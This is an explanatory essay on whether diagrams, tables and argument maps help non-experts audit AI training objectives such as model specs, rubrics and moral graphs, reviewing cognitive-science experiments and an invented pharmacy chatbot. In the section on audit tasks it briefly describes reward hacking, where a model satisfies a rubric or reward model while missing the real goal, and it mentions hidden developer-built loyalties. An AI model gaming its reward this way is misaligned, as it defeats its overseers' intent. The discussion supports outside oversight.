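# Do diagrams and argument maps help non-experts audit AI training objectives?

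## What auditing an AI objective asks of an outsider

A training objective is what developers reward or correct an AI model for during training. It can be a text, a set of rules, a table of scores, or a second model that has learned to score answers (a reward model). Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude first learn to predict text. Developers then use an objective to push them towards some answers and away from others, so whoever writes the objective strongly influences how the chatbot treats its users.

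An outside audit is a check of the objective by people who do not work for the developer and who can report or act on the faults they find. Some of these people are officials. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to describing the principles their model should follow, how it should rank them and which topics it should refuse. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* argues that these descriptions are meant to help the EU's AI Office judge whether a developer has its risks under control. Other outsiders are members of the public, and Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives the example of parents who want to know how a chatbot should behave with children. A non-expert is someone without training in machine learning, formal logic or argument analysis. Many outsiders are experts, and the faults they can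 find are a poor guide to what a non-expert parent could find.

Several developers and researchers say that outsiders can check an objective if it takes a form people can read, such as a list of rules or a graph.

### Where the claim comes from

The claim began as a complaint about human feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid workers compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to score new answers. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic pointed out that this takes tens of thousands of labels, and that publishing them would help little because "no one can feasibly understand or summarize the collective impact of so much information." They replaced the labels about harm with about ten principles in plain English and had a model compare answers using those principles. *Public Constitutional AI*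 (2024) quotes a stronger version of the claim from Anthropic, that humans "can easily specify, inspect, and understand the principles the AI system is following."

That first constitution left less open to inspection than this suggests, because its ten principles governed only harmlessness. Bai and colleagues kept human labels for helpfulness and trained a single reward model on both kinds of data. An outsider who had studied every principle would therefore have read only the harmlessness part of the objective. They also conceded that handing supervision to AI could obscure decisions as well as automate them.

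Developers now make the claim for much longer documents. A specification is a written or drawn statement of how a system should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the company's specification, the Model Spec, as a text that the public can "read, inspect, and debate". In January 2026, Anthropic gave a similar reason for publishing a new constitution for Claude, saying that it lets people tell which of the model's behaviours the company intended. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, find that developers around the world are publishing such documents with little independent guidance on how to write them.

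Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles. The new one explains its reasons at length and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases, where Anthropic grants that rules can make a model more "predictable, transparent, and testable". OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, regroups the guidance around five values, and OpenAI dropped most of its rules on style, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

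*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) describes how researchers have begun to use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer, as rewards in training. Rubrics appeal to them because the reward is then "decomposed and auditable rather than a scalar to be trusted", where a scalar is a single number. The 2022 argument arguably fits these rubrics better than it fits the constitutions that developers now publish.

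Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) make the claim for graphs in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They think a list of principles is hard to audit because nobody can tell which principle shaped which answer. They propose a moral graph instead. A chatbot interviewed 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and politics, about how an AI should answer one of three divisive requests. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. Nearly every participant (97%) arrived at a card that names a value and lists what the person pays attention to when choosing by it. GPT-4 then wrote short stories in which somebody moves from one value to another, and participants judged whether that person had become wiser. If a majority thought so, the researchers drew an arrow between the two cards. Each arrow applies only in a stated context, such as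 advising someone in distress. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers found the winning value for each context with PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised to rank web pages by the links between them.

Klingefjord and colleagues write that the "resulting graph itself is auditable" because a reader can trace each winning value back to what individual participants said. They base this claim on the graph's structure. In their study, 89% of participants thought the graph fair, but these people had just helped to build it, and judging a graph fair is a different skill from finding what is wrong with it. "Auditable" here is close to "traceable". If GPT-4 had slanted the story participants voted on, a reader could follow an arrow back to the voters without noticing, and Klingefjord and colleagues admit that their method is open to bias from the model. They also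 left training a model on the graph to future work. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) still lists the method under emerging research.

The proponents' best reason is that people can at least read rules. A critic can't usefully dispute one preference label among thousands, but can object to a written rule and compare it with its revision. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) worked from a list of differences between the old text and the new. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so fail to teach the model or the reader what OpenAI wants in hard cases. No one could have made that criticism from a set of preference labels. This is good evidence that written rules help outsiders, but only weak evidence that they help non-experts, because Mowshowitz is an experienced AI commentator who had already covered an earlier version in depth.

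### Rules, graphs and argument maps

A rule-based objective is a list of rules or criteria for what to reward. Usually an AI grader applies them: a model that scores another model's answers against the rules during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) sets out a common form of the arithmetic. Each criterion *k* has a weight *w*, and the weights add up to 1. The grader returns *J* = 1 if the answer meets the criterion and *J* = 0 if it does not. The score is the weighted sum:

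$$S = \sum_k w_k J_k$$

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an answer that meets the first and last criteria scores 0.7.

An outsider can read the criteria and the weights, but the ones and zeros that record whether an answer meets each criterion are harder to check. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) points out that even with written rules, a model decides whether an answer satisfies each one, and that this decision is opaque and can change from run to run. Even a consistent grader can be biased. The same paper cites two graders in live use that were almost perfectly consistent on a retest (reliability above 0.95) but showed severe position bias, meaning that an answer's position in the prompt affected the verdict.

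A graph-based objective consists of nodes and links, and what a link means depends on the kind of graph. In a decision tree, each node is a question about the case, each branch is a possible answer, and the end of the branch gives the outcome. In the moral graph, an arrow means that people found one value wiser than another.

An argument map can look much like a decision tree, with boxes and lines, but its boxes hold claims, and each line shows that one claim supports or opposes another. Readers learn what follows in each case from a decision tree, and why somebody thinks it should follow from an argument map. So an experiment in which argument maps helped people weigh reasons does not show that a decision tree would help them trace consequences.

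### An invented example: the pharmacy assistant

Suppose a chain of pharmacies trains a chatbot to answer customers' questions about medicines. The objective has five rules, which apply to each reply:

- R1: +2 for answering the question asked.
- R2: +1 for citing the official leaflet.
- R3: −3 for giving a prescription dose without telling the user to ask a pharmacist.
- R4: +1 if the user rates the reply helpful.
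- R5: if the user says it is an emergency, score only whether the reply gives the emergency number.

A customer asks whether to take ibuprofen with food. A reply that answers the question and cites the leaflet earns 2 + 1 = 3 points, plus one more under R4 if the customer rates it helpful. R3 and R5 do not apply here. An AI grader judges the reply on all the rules except R4.

As a diagram, the same objective is a small decision tree with a sum at the end of one branch:

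```
Does the user say it is an emergency?
|
+-- yes --> Does the reply give the emergency number?
|           (R5: score only this)
|
+-- no ---> Add up the points:
            R1  answers the question asked              +2
            R2  cites the official leaflet              +1
            R3  gives a prescription dose without
                telling the user to ask a pharmacist    -3
            R4  the user rates the reply helpful        +1
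```

Both versions contain the same rules and numbers, and only the order differs. A grader has to apply R5 first, but the list puts it last, so readers must work out for themselves that it applies first. The tree makes R5 the first fork. Experiments are needed to show whether this helps anyone find a fault.

An argument map for the pharmacy would contain claims and reasons but no points. Its top box might hold the claim that R3 is a good rule. A supporting box could hold the reason that the right dose depends on a patient's other medicines, which the chatbot may not know about. An opposing box could hold the objection that a customer who has just spoken to the pharmacist gains nothing from a second trip to the counter.

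### The five tasks of an audit

An auditor of the pharmacy's objective has to read it, judge the reasons given for it, check whether it allows harm, work out which behaviour it rewards, and check that the developer trained the model on it and that the model learned it. Later tasks tend to depend on earlier ones, but someone might spot a harmful case without considering the reasons for the objective. When developers promise that people can read and inspect their rules, they mostly mean the first task.

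Claude's constitution runs to over 35,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, as Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new constitution*. That is perhaps 26,000 English words, whereas an objective with five rules looks trivial to read. Anthropic warns at the start of *Claude's Constitution* that it wrote the document primarily for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility, while OpenAI names humans as the main audience for the Model Spec. A useful practical standard is that someone has read the pharmacy's objective if, given a conversation and the grader's findings, they can name the rules that apply and work out the score.

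A person can meet that standard and still be a poor judge of why the rules are there. An auditor needs some knowledge of medicines and some skill in weighing arguments to judge whether citing the leaflet deserves a point because the leaflet is reliable or because the citation protects the chain from complaints. Reading the rules doesn't provide that knowledge or skill. Longer explanations add to the auditor's work. Anthropic's, for example, give outsiders more reasoning to inspect and more persuasive language to separate from it.

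A set of rules can be unsafe even when there are sound reasons for each one, because rules act together. To check for harm, the auditor looks for a case in which the model could follow the rules and somebody would still get hurt. This search has no natural end, so if the auditor finds no such case, the rules may be good or the auditor may have stopped too soon.

Experiments can avoid this problem by planting faults in some specifications and leaving others sound. The hit rate is the share of faulty specifications that a person flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound ones that the person wrongly flags. Someone who flags 8 of 10 faulty specifications and 2 of 10 sound ones has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%, and can evidently tell the two apart. Someone who flags all 20 has a rate of 100% on both measures, and their flags don't help the developer tell which specifications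 are faulty. Studies of diagrams need to measure both rates, because a format that only made readers more suspicious would raise both, and would look like a success if only hits were counted. Correctly flagging a faulty specification is error detection. The developer also needs to know which rule to change, and identifying that rule (error localization) is harder.

Rules can allow a reply without rewarding it. The pharmacy's rules, for example, allow the chatbot to reply in rhyme but give it no points for doing so. Training pushes a model towards whatever scores highest, so the auditor has to compare the total scores of many possible replies, including some that no pharmacist would think of giving. *ImpossibleRubrics* describes the danger that a rubric used as the reward is only a stand-in for the real goal, and a model can satisfy the rubric while missing the goal. Reward models trained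 on human labels have the same weakness, for instance when they give higher scores to longer answers that are no better. A list of criteria lets the reader see the stand-in, but the reader still has to work out how a model could exploit it.

An auditor who gets all of this right has correctly forecast what the rules reward, but the chatbot may still behave otherwise. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and lists several reasons why its models do not yet fully match it. Training can lag behind a revision of the text or accidentally teach contrary behaviour, and it never covers every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in a new situation. An outsider cannot tell from the pharmacy's five rules whether the chain used them, how the grader turned them into scores, or what the chatbot learned.

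Evidence that a model follows its specification has to come from the developer or from tests of the model. Chan argues that published specifications are likely to benefit the public only if such evidence exists. Without it, people may trust a model that ignores its specification, and a developer could respond to criticism by editing the document without changing the model. Chan grants that outsiders who have the evidence may lack the time or technical background to use it. Even perfect adherence to the specification would not rule out a secret loyalty, since a developer who had built one in would be unlikely to write it down.

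## Reading and remembering: diagrams compared with text and tables

The pharmacy's list and tree contain the same rules and numbers, so an auditor with unlimited patience would score each reply the same way using either one. If the tree helps, it must do so by saving the auditor some work.

### Where the saving comes from

In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) explain how a diagram can do this. They call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could rebuild either one from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if any conclusion that is quick and easy to draw from one is just as quick and easy to draw from the other. The pharmacy's list and tree are informationally equivalent, but whether they are computationally equivalent depends on what the reader is trying to do with them.

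Larkin and Simon split that work into search (finding the relevant pieces), recognition (noticing that the pieces match something the reader knows how to use) and inference (drawing the conclusion). Text puts statements in a single sequence, so a reader who needs two statements from different paragraphs has to remember the first while looking for the second. A diagram arranges information by position on the page, so related pieces can go side by side.

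Larkin and Simon's main example is a physics problem. Two weights hang from ropes that run over three pulleys, and the reader must find how heavy the second weight has to be for everything to balance. The answer is five times the first weight, and the solution takes the same seven steps in words and in a drawing. Larkin and Simon wrote the problem as a list of statements and counted 138 that a reader would have to look at to solve it. When they arranged the same statements by location, each step needed only what was at the current spot or right next to it, so the reader had to do almost no searching. The count of 138 assumes a reader who goes through the list line by line, but everyone the researchers had watched drew a sketch.

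In that count, the two steps that required the most searching were the ones where the reader had to make sure that a weight hung from *no other* rope, because confirming that something is missing from a list means reading the whole list. Someone scoring a reply under the pharmacy's rules has the same problem. The 2 points from R1 count only if no later rule cancels them, and R5, at the bottom of the list, can cancel them. This check takes seconds with five rules but serious work in a document as long as Claude's constitution, and drawing each exception right beside its rule would remove most of that work.

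Diagrams also help recognition. Anyone who draws a line crossing two parallel lines can see the eight angles it forms and which ones match, even if the written description doesn't include any angles. Larkin and Simon expected diagrams and text to differ much less for inference.

They said a diagram saves search only if whoever drew it grouped the information that readers use together, and that it helps only readers who know how to use it. Anyone can see where the pieces stand on a chessboard, but a strong player also sees an open file, a run of empty squares leading towards the opponent's side. A parent looking at a graph of values may likewise see every box and arrow but miss the pattern that matters.

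### Drawing the alternatives

Bauer and Johnson-Laird (1993), in *How Diagrams can Improve Reasoning*, tested whether diagrams help with inference, where Larkin and Simon had expected them to help least. In one problem, the premises were that Raphael is in Tacoma or Julia is in Atlanta, or both, and that Julia is in Atlanta or Paul is in Philadelphia, or both. Participants had to work out what follows.

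Most people find this surprisingly hard. The two statements leave five possibilities open:

| Raphael in Tacoma | Julia in Atlanta | Paul in Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes |

Julia is in Atlanta in the first four rows. In the fifth she isn't, but Raphael is in Tacoma and Paul is in Philadelphia. So the answer is that either Julia is in Atlanta, or Raphael is in Tacoma and Paul is in Philadelphia. Bauer and Johnson-Laird were testing the theory that people reason by imagining possible situations and make mistakes because they can't keep several in mind at once. If the theory is right, a diagram that lays out the possibilities should help.

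Their first diagrams showed each person inside an oval for a city and joined the ovals with a symbol, a square for "or both" and a crossed circle for "but not both". Readers drew the right conclusion 28% of the time from these diagrams and 32% of the time from the words. They still had to interpret the symbols, just as they had to interpret the words, and the diagrams did not picture the case where Raphael is *not* in Tacoma.

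The second experiment used a diagram more like a jigsaw. Each person was a shape that fitted only the slot for their city, and the reader had to complete a path across the page by putting shapes into slots. Readers could now see that leaving Julia's slot empty meant filling the other two. The participants were 48 Princeton undergraduates with no training in formal logic. Half worked from diagrams and half from words. Some had problems about people and cities and others had the same problems about switches and lights, but the topic made no difference. The diagram readers got 74% of the problems right and took 99 seconds per problem, compared with 46% and 135 seconds for those who worked from words.

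The effect is large, but the sample was small and consisted of students at a selective university. The comparison between the two kinds of diagram is weaker than the one between diagrams and words, because it uses results from two separate experiments, and accuracy on the verbal problems also differed between them (32% and 46%). Still, the results strongly suggest that presenting information as a diagram is not enough on its own to help readers.

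The pharmacy's tree is somewhere between the two designs. It shows one pair of alternatives, emergency or no emergency, but the branch for ordinary questions ends in a box with four rules. Any of the four may or may not apply to a given reply, so the reader has to imagine the 16 combinations. A tree that showed them all would have 18 endings, including the two on the emergency branch, and would still be readable. With 20 such rules, it would have more than a million. The kind of diagram that worked for Bauer and Johnson-Laird is therefore an option for a small part of an objective, such as one rule and its exceptions, but impractical for a whole objective.

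### Argument maps and memory

Argument maps can present longer material. In *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool*, Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2010) gave 400 undergraduates ten minutes to study an argument about whether computers can think. The argument had either 30 or 50 propositions, and students saw it either as text or as a map, in colour or in black and white. Students who studied a map remembered more of the argument than those who read the text, but did not understand it better. The 50-proposition version was hard to take in within ten minutes.

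Three more experiments show how large the advantage is and how long it lasts. In *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory*, Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013) began with 131 first-year students and the 30-proposition argument. In the memory test, students saw a claim followed by "because" or "but" and had to supply the missing reason or objection. In a lecture hall, map readers scored 8.0 out of 28 and text readers 5.8, so even the map readers missed more than two thirds of the points. The effect size *d*, which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, was about 0.5, which psychologists usually call a medium effect.

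In the comprehension test, readers judged whether each of 12 propositions supported or opposed the central claim. Guessing would give an average score of 6. Text readers scored a little over 7 and map readers about 6.5, but the difference was not significant. This result is awkward for argument maps, whose purpose is to show which claims support which.

The second experiment used an argument about whether aggression has biological causes, gave students 15 minutes, and tested their memory twice. Of the 286 students who took the first test, 199 came back a week later. The scores are out of 24:

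| Argument and time of test | Text | Map | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 propositions, same day | 7.8 | 10.8 | 0.8 |
| 30 propositions, a week later | 6.3 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| 50 propositions, same day | 5.3 | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| 50 propositions, a week later | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

After a week, the difference between maps and text was no longer significant. The researchers had expected maps to help most with the larger argument, because it gives readers more to keep track of. If anything, the average advantage was greater for the smaller argument, but the statistical tests did not confirm that size made a difference. The effect of size is relevant to AI specifications, which contain far more than 50 propositions.

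In the last experiment, 136 students read a text about gun rights and then filled in a half-finished map, filled in a half-finished outline, or wrote a summary. The map group scored 9.4 out of 24, the outline group 7.8 and the summary group 4.8. The map and outline groups both scored clearly higher than the summary group, but the difference between them was not significant. Since an outline is just indented text, much of a map's benefit may come from sorting claims into levels, which a developer can do in an ordinary document.

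These results are hard to apply to an audit because auditors can keep the document open. In the experiment that tested comprehension, the researchers collected the reading material before both tests, so students who misjudged a proposition may have understood it at the time and then forgotten it. Memory matters to auditors mostly when a document is too long to keep looking things up, and the maps' advantage looked weakest for long documents.

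These students had also had only one lecture on maps, but had been reading text for most of their lives. In *Effectiveness of computer-assisted argument mapping for comprehension, recall, and retention*, Eftekhari and Sotoudehnama (2018) gave 120 Iranian undergraduates studying English much more practice, teaching them argument mapping over 12 sessions. One group used software and the other used pen and paper. The students then read a small or a large map for 15 minutes. The software group did better at comprehension, immediate recall and a later retention test, and the size of the map made no significant difference.

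The experiment had no group that read plain text, so it can't show whether maps improve comprehension over text, the gain that Dwyer and colleagues had looked for and not found. It shows that one way of teaching and presenting maps worked better than another. It also suggests that readers can cope with large maps after a good deal of practice, which most members of the public have not had.

### Tables against graphs

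Managers and developers who have to read security risk assessments face a task closer to the auditor's. Security specialists write these assessments to set out who might attack a system, which weaknesses the attacker could use, what damage would follow and what would prevent it. Industry mostly presents them as tables, while academics mostly propose graphs.

Vessey's theory of cognitive fit, from information systems research, holds that a format works when it suits the task, with tables better for looking things up and graphs better for spatial relationships. *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, by Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, tested both formats on two groups of students, 69 and then 83, in Italy and Brazil. Students given tables did better on simple questions and, in some cases, on complex ones. Graphs might have been expected to do well because risk assessments are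 full of chains (this attacker uses that weakness to cause this incident). The researchers' explanation is that a row of a table can also show a chain.

Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi (2017), in *Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models*, tested whether working professionals do better with diagrams than with tables. They asked 61 professionals, with almost ten years' work experience on average, to read a risk assessment for an online bank. Each person saw it in one of three formats: a table, a diagram with icons for the different kinds of element, or the same diagram with written labels instead of icons. A typical question was which weaknesses could lead to an unauthorised transaction through the bank's app.

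The researchers scored answers for precision, the share of the reader's items that were correct, and completeness, the share of the correct items that the reader listed. They call completeness "recall", but it has nothing to do with memory here. If the right answer has four items and a reader lists three, two of them correct, precision is 2/3 and completeness is 1/2.

| Format | Precision | Completeness |
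|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Diagram with written labels | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Diagram with icons | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Readers of the icon diagram missed more than a third of the items they should have found. Written labels seem to have closed much of the gap with the table. The labelled diagram was statistically equivalent to the table on precision, but its readers still missed more items than table readers did. The advantage of labels over icons is less certain, because the difference in completeness was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

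These numbers probably make the table look somewhat better than it was. By mistake, five of the twelve questions for the diagram readers used terms from the table. The researchers excluded those five for everybody, but struggling with a badly worded question may well have hurt people's performance on the next one, and the diagram readers did rate the questions as less clear. Results in the student experiments differed in the same direction, though, so the mistake is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

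The table's lead over the graphs was about the same on the harder questions combined as on the simplest ones. The hardest questions required following two links and then picking out the lowest value. But all the questions were look-ups, and none required participants to notice that something was wrong with the risk assessment.

The risk table probably did better because it gave every possible attack its own row, even where that meant repeating most of the row above. The graph combined several attacks and left readers to follow the lines. Repetition makes a document longer, but it puts everything a reader needs for one answer in one place, as Larkin and Simon recommend. They define a diagram as information arranged by its position in two dimensions, and a table arguably meets that definition. The results therefore fit their theory quite well, but contradict the assumption that "visual" means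 boxes and arrows.

People's preferences are weak evidence of which format works better. In earlier work by the same group, students rated visual methods of risk assessment as more effective than textual ones, although the results were about equally good. Labunets and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sharafi and colleagues on software requirements, in which readers preferred a graph to text even though they were no more accurate with it and took considerably longer. So if members of the public say a developer's graph of its objective is clear, that is little evidence that they read it correctly.

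### Safety standards as text and as diagrams

The material that most resembles an AI specification comes from aviation and railway safety standards, which can run to hundreds of pages of requirements. Outside assessors check whether a manufacturer has met them. In *Do Models Improve the Understanding of Safety Compliance Needs?*, De la Vara, Marín and colleagues (2016) gave computer science students in Madrid a two-page excerpt from one of two standards, or diagrams of the same excerpt in UML, the usual set of notations for diagramming software. The students answered six questions, such as what a certain set of requirements had to conform to.

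This was a pilot, with 15 usable participants after the researchers had dropped six for careless answers, and they ran no statistical tests. Their measure of effectiveness combined precision and completeness into one score, the F-measure:

$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{completeness}}{\text{precision} + \text{completeness}}$$

Students with diagrams averaged 0.58, 2% higher than the 0.57 for students with text. Efficiency, the score divided by the minutes taken, was 24% lower with diagrams. Most students said the diagrams were hard to understand.

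Much of the diagrams' poor result came from one question, which asked when particular requirements apply. The original standards give this information in a compact table. The diagram version spread it over 14 to 17 boxes with 16 to 22 lines between them, and most students who had the diagram got the question wrong. Without that question, the diagrams came out 15% ahead. This pattern makes sense, although leaving out an inconvenient question after seeing the results is normally a bad sign. The diagrams did well against prose but badly against a table, and tables had also beaten graphs in the security experiments.

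De la Vara, Marín and colleagues (2017) ran a follow-up, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Understanding of Safety Compliance Needs with Models*, in which 16 students each used both diagrams and the original standards. Effectiveness was 17% higher with diagrams and efficiency 15% higher, but neither difference was significant. Students again seemed to do better with the original standards at working out when requirements apply, and the researchers suggested combining diagrams with tables.

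Three years later, De la Vara, Marín and colleagues (2020) reported a significant result in *An empirical evaluation of the use of models to improve the understanding*, having switched to a notation that resembles one for drawing software development processes. The 20 undergraduates they tested were 22% more effective and 38% more efficient with the diagrams than with text. On average, the students remained undecided about whether the diagrams were easier to understand. The researchers warn that results might differ for experienced practitioners.

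Changing the notation after disappointing results is a sensible way to develop a good diagram, but it gives weaker evidence that diagrams in general beat text, especially when the samples are this small and all come from one group of researchers. A developer who wanted to use this finding would have to test and revise its own diagrams in the same way, and probably couldn't assume that the first version works.

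The students were also reading two pages at a time and, as computer scientists, had seen UML in their courses. In the pilot, the three who had taken the most courses with such diagrams all agreed that the diagrams were easy to understand. A parent or patient reading an AI objective usually won't have taken such a course.

### Readers who leave the picture alone

Research on medical statistics includes more people without technical training. Suppose that 10 in 100 people have an infection, and a test detects 9 of those 10 but gives a false alarm for 9 of the 90 healthy people. Someone with a positive result then has a one in two chance of being infected, because 9 of the 18 positive results are correct. Working this out takes Bayesian reasoning, which means updating a probability in light of new evidence, and people are bad at it. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (Cui,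 Lo and Liu, 2023) reviews three decades of attempts to help them with pictures.

Many attempts worked, especially grids of small icons, one for each person. With these grids, most fourth-graders in one study could solve at least half of such problems. Witt and Dhami improved people's judgments further by placing the icons for people who were ill and tested positive next to the icons for the others who tested positive, which fairly directly confirms Larkin and Simon's point about grouping.

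The wording of the numbers often mattered more than the diagram. In an experiment with tree diagrams and two-by-two tables, people given probabilities solved 2% of the problems without a diagram and 6% with one. When the figures were counts of people ("9 of those 10"), they solved 26% without a diagram and 51% with one. The diagram helped more when the numbers were already easy to use, which suggests putting an obscure rule in an AI objective into plain terms before diagramming it.

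Other attempts failed, and the review gives some idea of why. In a study by Khan and colleagues, only 20% of participants solved a problem about breast cancer screening, and pictures did not significantly improve the results. Although 89% said they had used the picture, some found it confusing and relied on the text alone, and others doubted its credibility. Such distrust seems even more likely when the picture comes from a company describing its own product.

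People who are good with numbers do better at these problems, and in two studies skill with graphs or numbers seemed to matter more than the style of the picture. The evidence on spatial ability conflicts. In one study, people with low spatial ability seemed to do worse with pictures, and those with high ability seemed to get no benefit. Brase and Hill found instead that people with high spatial ability did better with or without a picture. Cui and colleagues chose prominent studies rather than trying to cover them all, so their review can't settle how often pictures help. But it suggests that replacing text with a diagram is risky, because readers who can't use the diagram or don't believe it still need the text.

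### The pharmacy's rules as a list, a table and a map

Nobody in these experiments read an AI objective, and most participants were students. What follows for the pharmacy is therefore a prediction. Here are its rules as a table:

| Rule | Emergency? | What counts | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| R5 | yes | gives the emergency number | the only thing scored |
| R1 | no | answers the question asked | +2 |
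| R2 | no | cites the official leaflet | +1 |
| R3 | no | gives a prescription dose without telling the user to ask a pharmacist | −3 |
| R4 | no | the user rates the reply helpful | +1 |

Suppose a customer writes that it is an emergency and asks how much of a medicine to take. A reader using the original list may well start adding points under R1 and R2 before reaching R5. A reader using the table or the tree should avoid that mistake, because the emergency comes first in both. The table should work at least as well as the tree, given how tables compared with graphs in the security experiments. Moving R5 to the top of the list might work nearly as well and would take almost no effort. With only five rules, most readers would probably get most scores right in any format.

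The choice of format should matter more as the objective grows. Klingefjord and colleagues' moral graph has 85 values and 100 arrows, at least five times as many boxes as the diagram that the Madrid students had trouble with. A table with a row for each arrow, giving the context and the two values, would be long and repetitive, but a reader interested in one kind of conversation could go straight to the rows for it.

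An argument map of the pharmacy's rules would probably help readers remember a little better, at least for the rest of the day, that R3 exists because the right dose depends on a patient's other medicines. The experiments by Dwyer and colleagues give no reason to expect that the map would also help readers tell which claims count for R3 and which count against it. Nobody could use the map to score a reply, because it contains no points.

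## Judging the reasons offered for an objective

The pharmacy chain might defend R2, which gives a point for citing the official leaflet, by arguing that leaflets are accurate, so replies that cite them are safer. An auditor who can score every reply correctly still has to decide whether this is a good reason. The argument has a gap, because a chatbot can cite a leaflet and misquote it. A map of the argument might help the auditor notice the gap. It might also make weak reasoning look orderly, which would make the auditor more convinced without improving their understanding.

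### Toulmin's six parts

In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided everyday arguments into six parts. Toulmin's own example was about a man called Harry, and the pharmacy's argument for R2 fits the same boxes:

| Part | Toulmin's example | The pharmacy's R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim (the conclusion) | Harry is a British citizen | Replies that cite the leaflet are safer |
| Grounds (the evidence) | Harry was born in Bermuda | Leaflets are accurate |
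| Warrant (the rule that links grounds to claim) | People born in Bermuda are generally British citizens | A reply that cites an accurate source is accurate too |
| Backing (support for the warrant) | Statutes and other legislation | Pharmacists' checks of past replies |
| Qualifier (how strong the claim is) | Presumably | Usually |
| Rebuttal (the exceptions) | Unless Harry's parents were foreigners, or Harry has become an American | Unless the reply misquotes the leaflet |

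Anyone who tries to fill in the last row for R2 has a good chance of finding the gap. By the early 2000s, developers were building software that had intelligence analysts set out their reasoning in boxes like these, with almost no evidence that it helped. *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* (Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues, 2004), a report from the American research organisation MITRE, tested the idea on 22 employees of a research company. Of the 20 who described their background, 16 had a master's degree or a doctorate, and half had worked in intelligence analysis.

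Twelve of the 22 participants read an article arguing that better health care in the US can also be cheaper. The other ten read one arguing that the Saudi monarchy would not survive the next ten years. The researchers had edited both articles to seem reasonable but have serious holes, and neither article addressed any objections. Participants rated how sound the argument was on a five-point scale, worked through a six-page tutorial on Toulmin's parts, and filled in a blank template for their article, which took 44 minutes on average. Then they rated the argument again.

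The second half of the experiment tested communication. Twenty participants received a template that someone else had filled in for the article they had not read. They rated the argument from the template alone, then read the article and rated the argument again.

| Comparison | Health care | Saudi monarchy |
|---|---|---|
| After filling in a template, compared with before | 0.6 points less sound | 0.2 points more sound |
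| From somebody else's template, compared with the article | 1.2 points less sound | 0.2 points less sound |

Only the two differences for health care were statistically significant, so filling in the boxes made readers more critical of the flawed health care article but not of the flawed Saudi one. Cheikes and colleagues had written the Saudi article to match Toulmin's parts, and they suggest that structuring may help most with badly organised arguments.

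That is plausible, but the evidence for any benefit is thin. The 0.6-point change was significant on a one-sided test and would not have been on the usual two-sided one. There was no control group, so people who spent 44 minutes rereading the article might have turned against it just as much. Both articles were flawed, so the experiment couldn't measure how often people would wrongly criticise a sound one. The change could therefore reflect harshness rather than better judgement.

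The templates also varied widely. For the Saudi article, one person listed a single piece of evidence and another listed 22, and the templates ran from 98 words to 1,205. Nine of the ten people entered something under "rebuttal", although the article contained no rebuttals. Apparently most of them thought of objections themselves or mistook something else for a rebuttal. An auditor should think of objections, but anyone who saw only the finished template could not have known that the article ignored them.

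The 1.2-point difference has two possible explanations. The templates may have exposed weaknesses that the article's prose then hid again, which would support using maps. Or people may have marked the argument down because they couldn't follow the template. Cheikes and colleagues favour the second explanation because the gap was widest among people who found the templates hardest to understand. If they are right, confused readers reached the correct verdict for a bad reason. An audit that recorded only outsiders' verdicts, and not the faults they had found, would have counted this as a success.

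### Reading the other side's map

A developer that publishes a map of its reasons will make the map itself, and readers will see only the finished version. Cullen and Sharma, in *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, tested how a finished map affects readers who dislike its conclusion. They recruited North Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Its workers lean liberal, so the researchers chose an argument for a wall along the US border with Mexico. The argument, adapted from a magazine essay, was that a wall is morally no different from a visa requirement.

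Some participants read the argument as prose, while others read the same claims as a map that used colour, lines and shapes to show which claims supported which. Before and after reading, they rated their support for the wall on a seven-point scale. Among opponents of the wall, support rose by 0.28 points after the map and by 0.06 after the prose. The difference of 0.22 points is under 4% of the scale's range. It corresponds to an effect size of 0.42, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.84, so the true effect could be close to zero.

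The result was clearer for ratings of how intelligent the argument was. Among people who read the prose, opponents of the wall rated the argument as less intelligent than supporters did, but this gap disappeared among people who read the map. Opponents who read the map rated the argument much higher than opponents who read the prose did (*d* = 0.63).

Cullen and Sharma tested whether the map just looked clever by making a jumbled version, in which they moved the claims around without regard to their logical relations. It looked much like the real map but contained no argument. Opponents of the wall gave it 3.6 for intelligence and supporters gave it 4.8, so the gap between the groups returned. The jumbled map did not differ significantly from the prose on any measure. This is decent evidence that boxes and colours don't persuade people by themselves, and that readers of the real map responded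 to how the claims fitted together.

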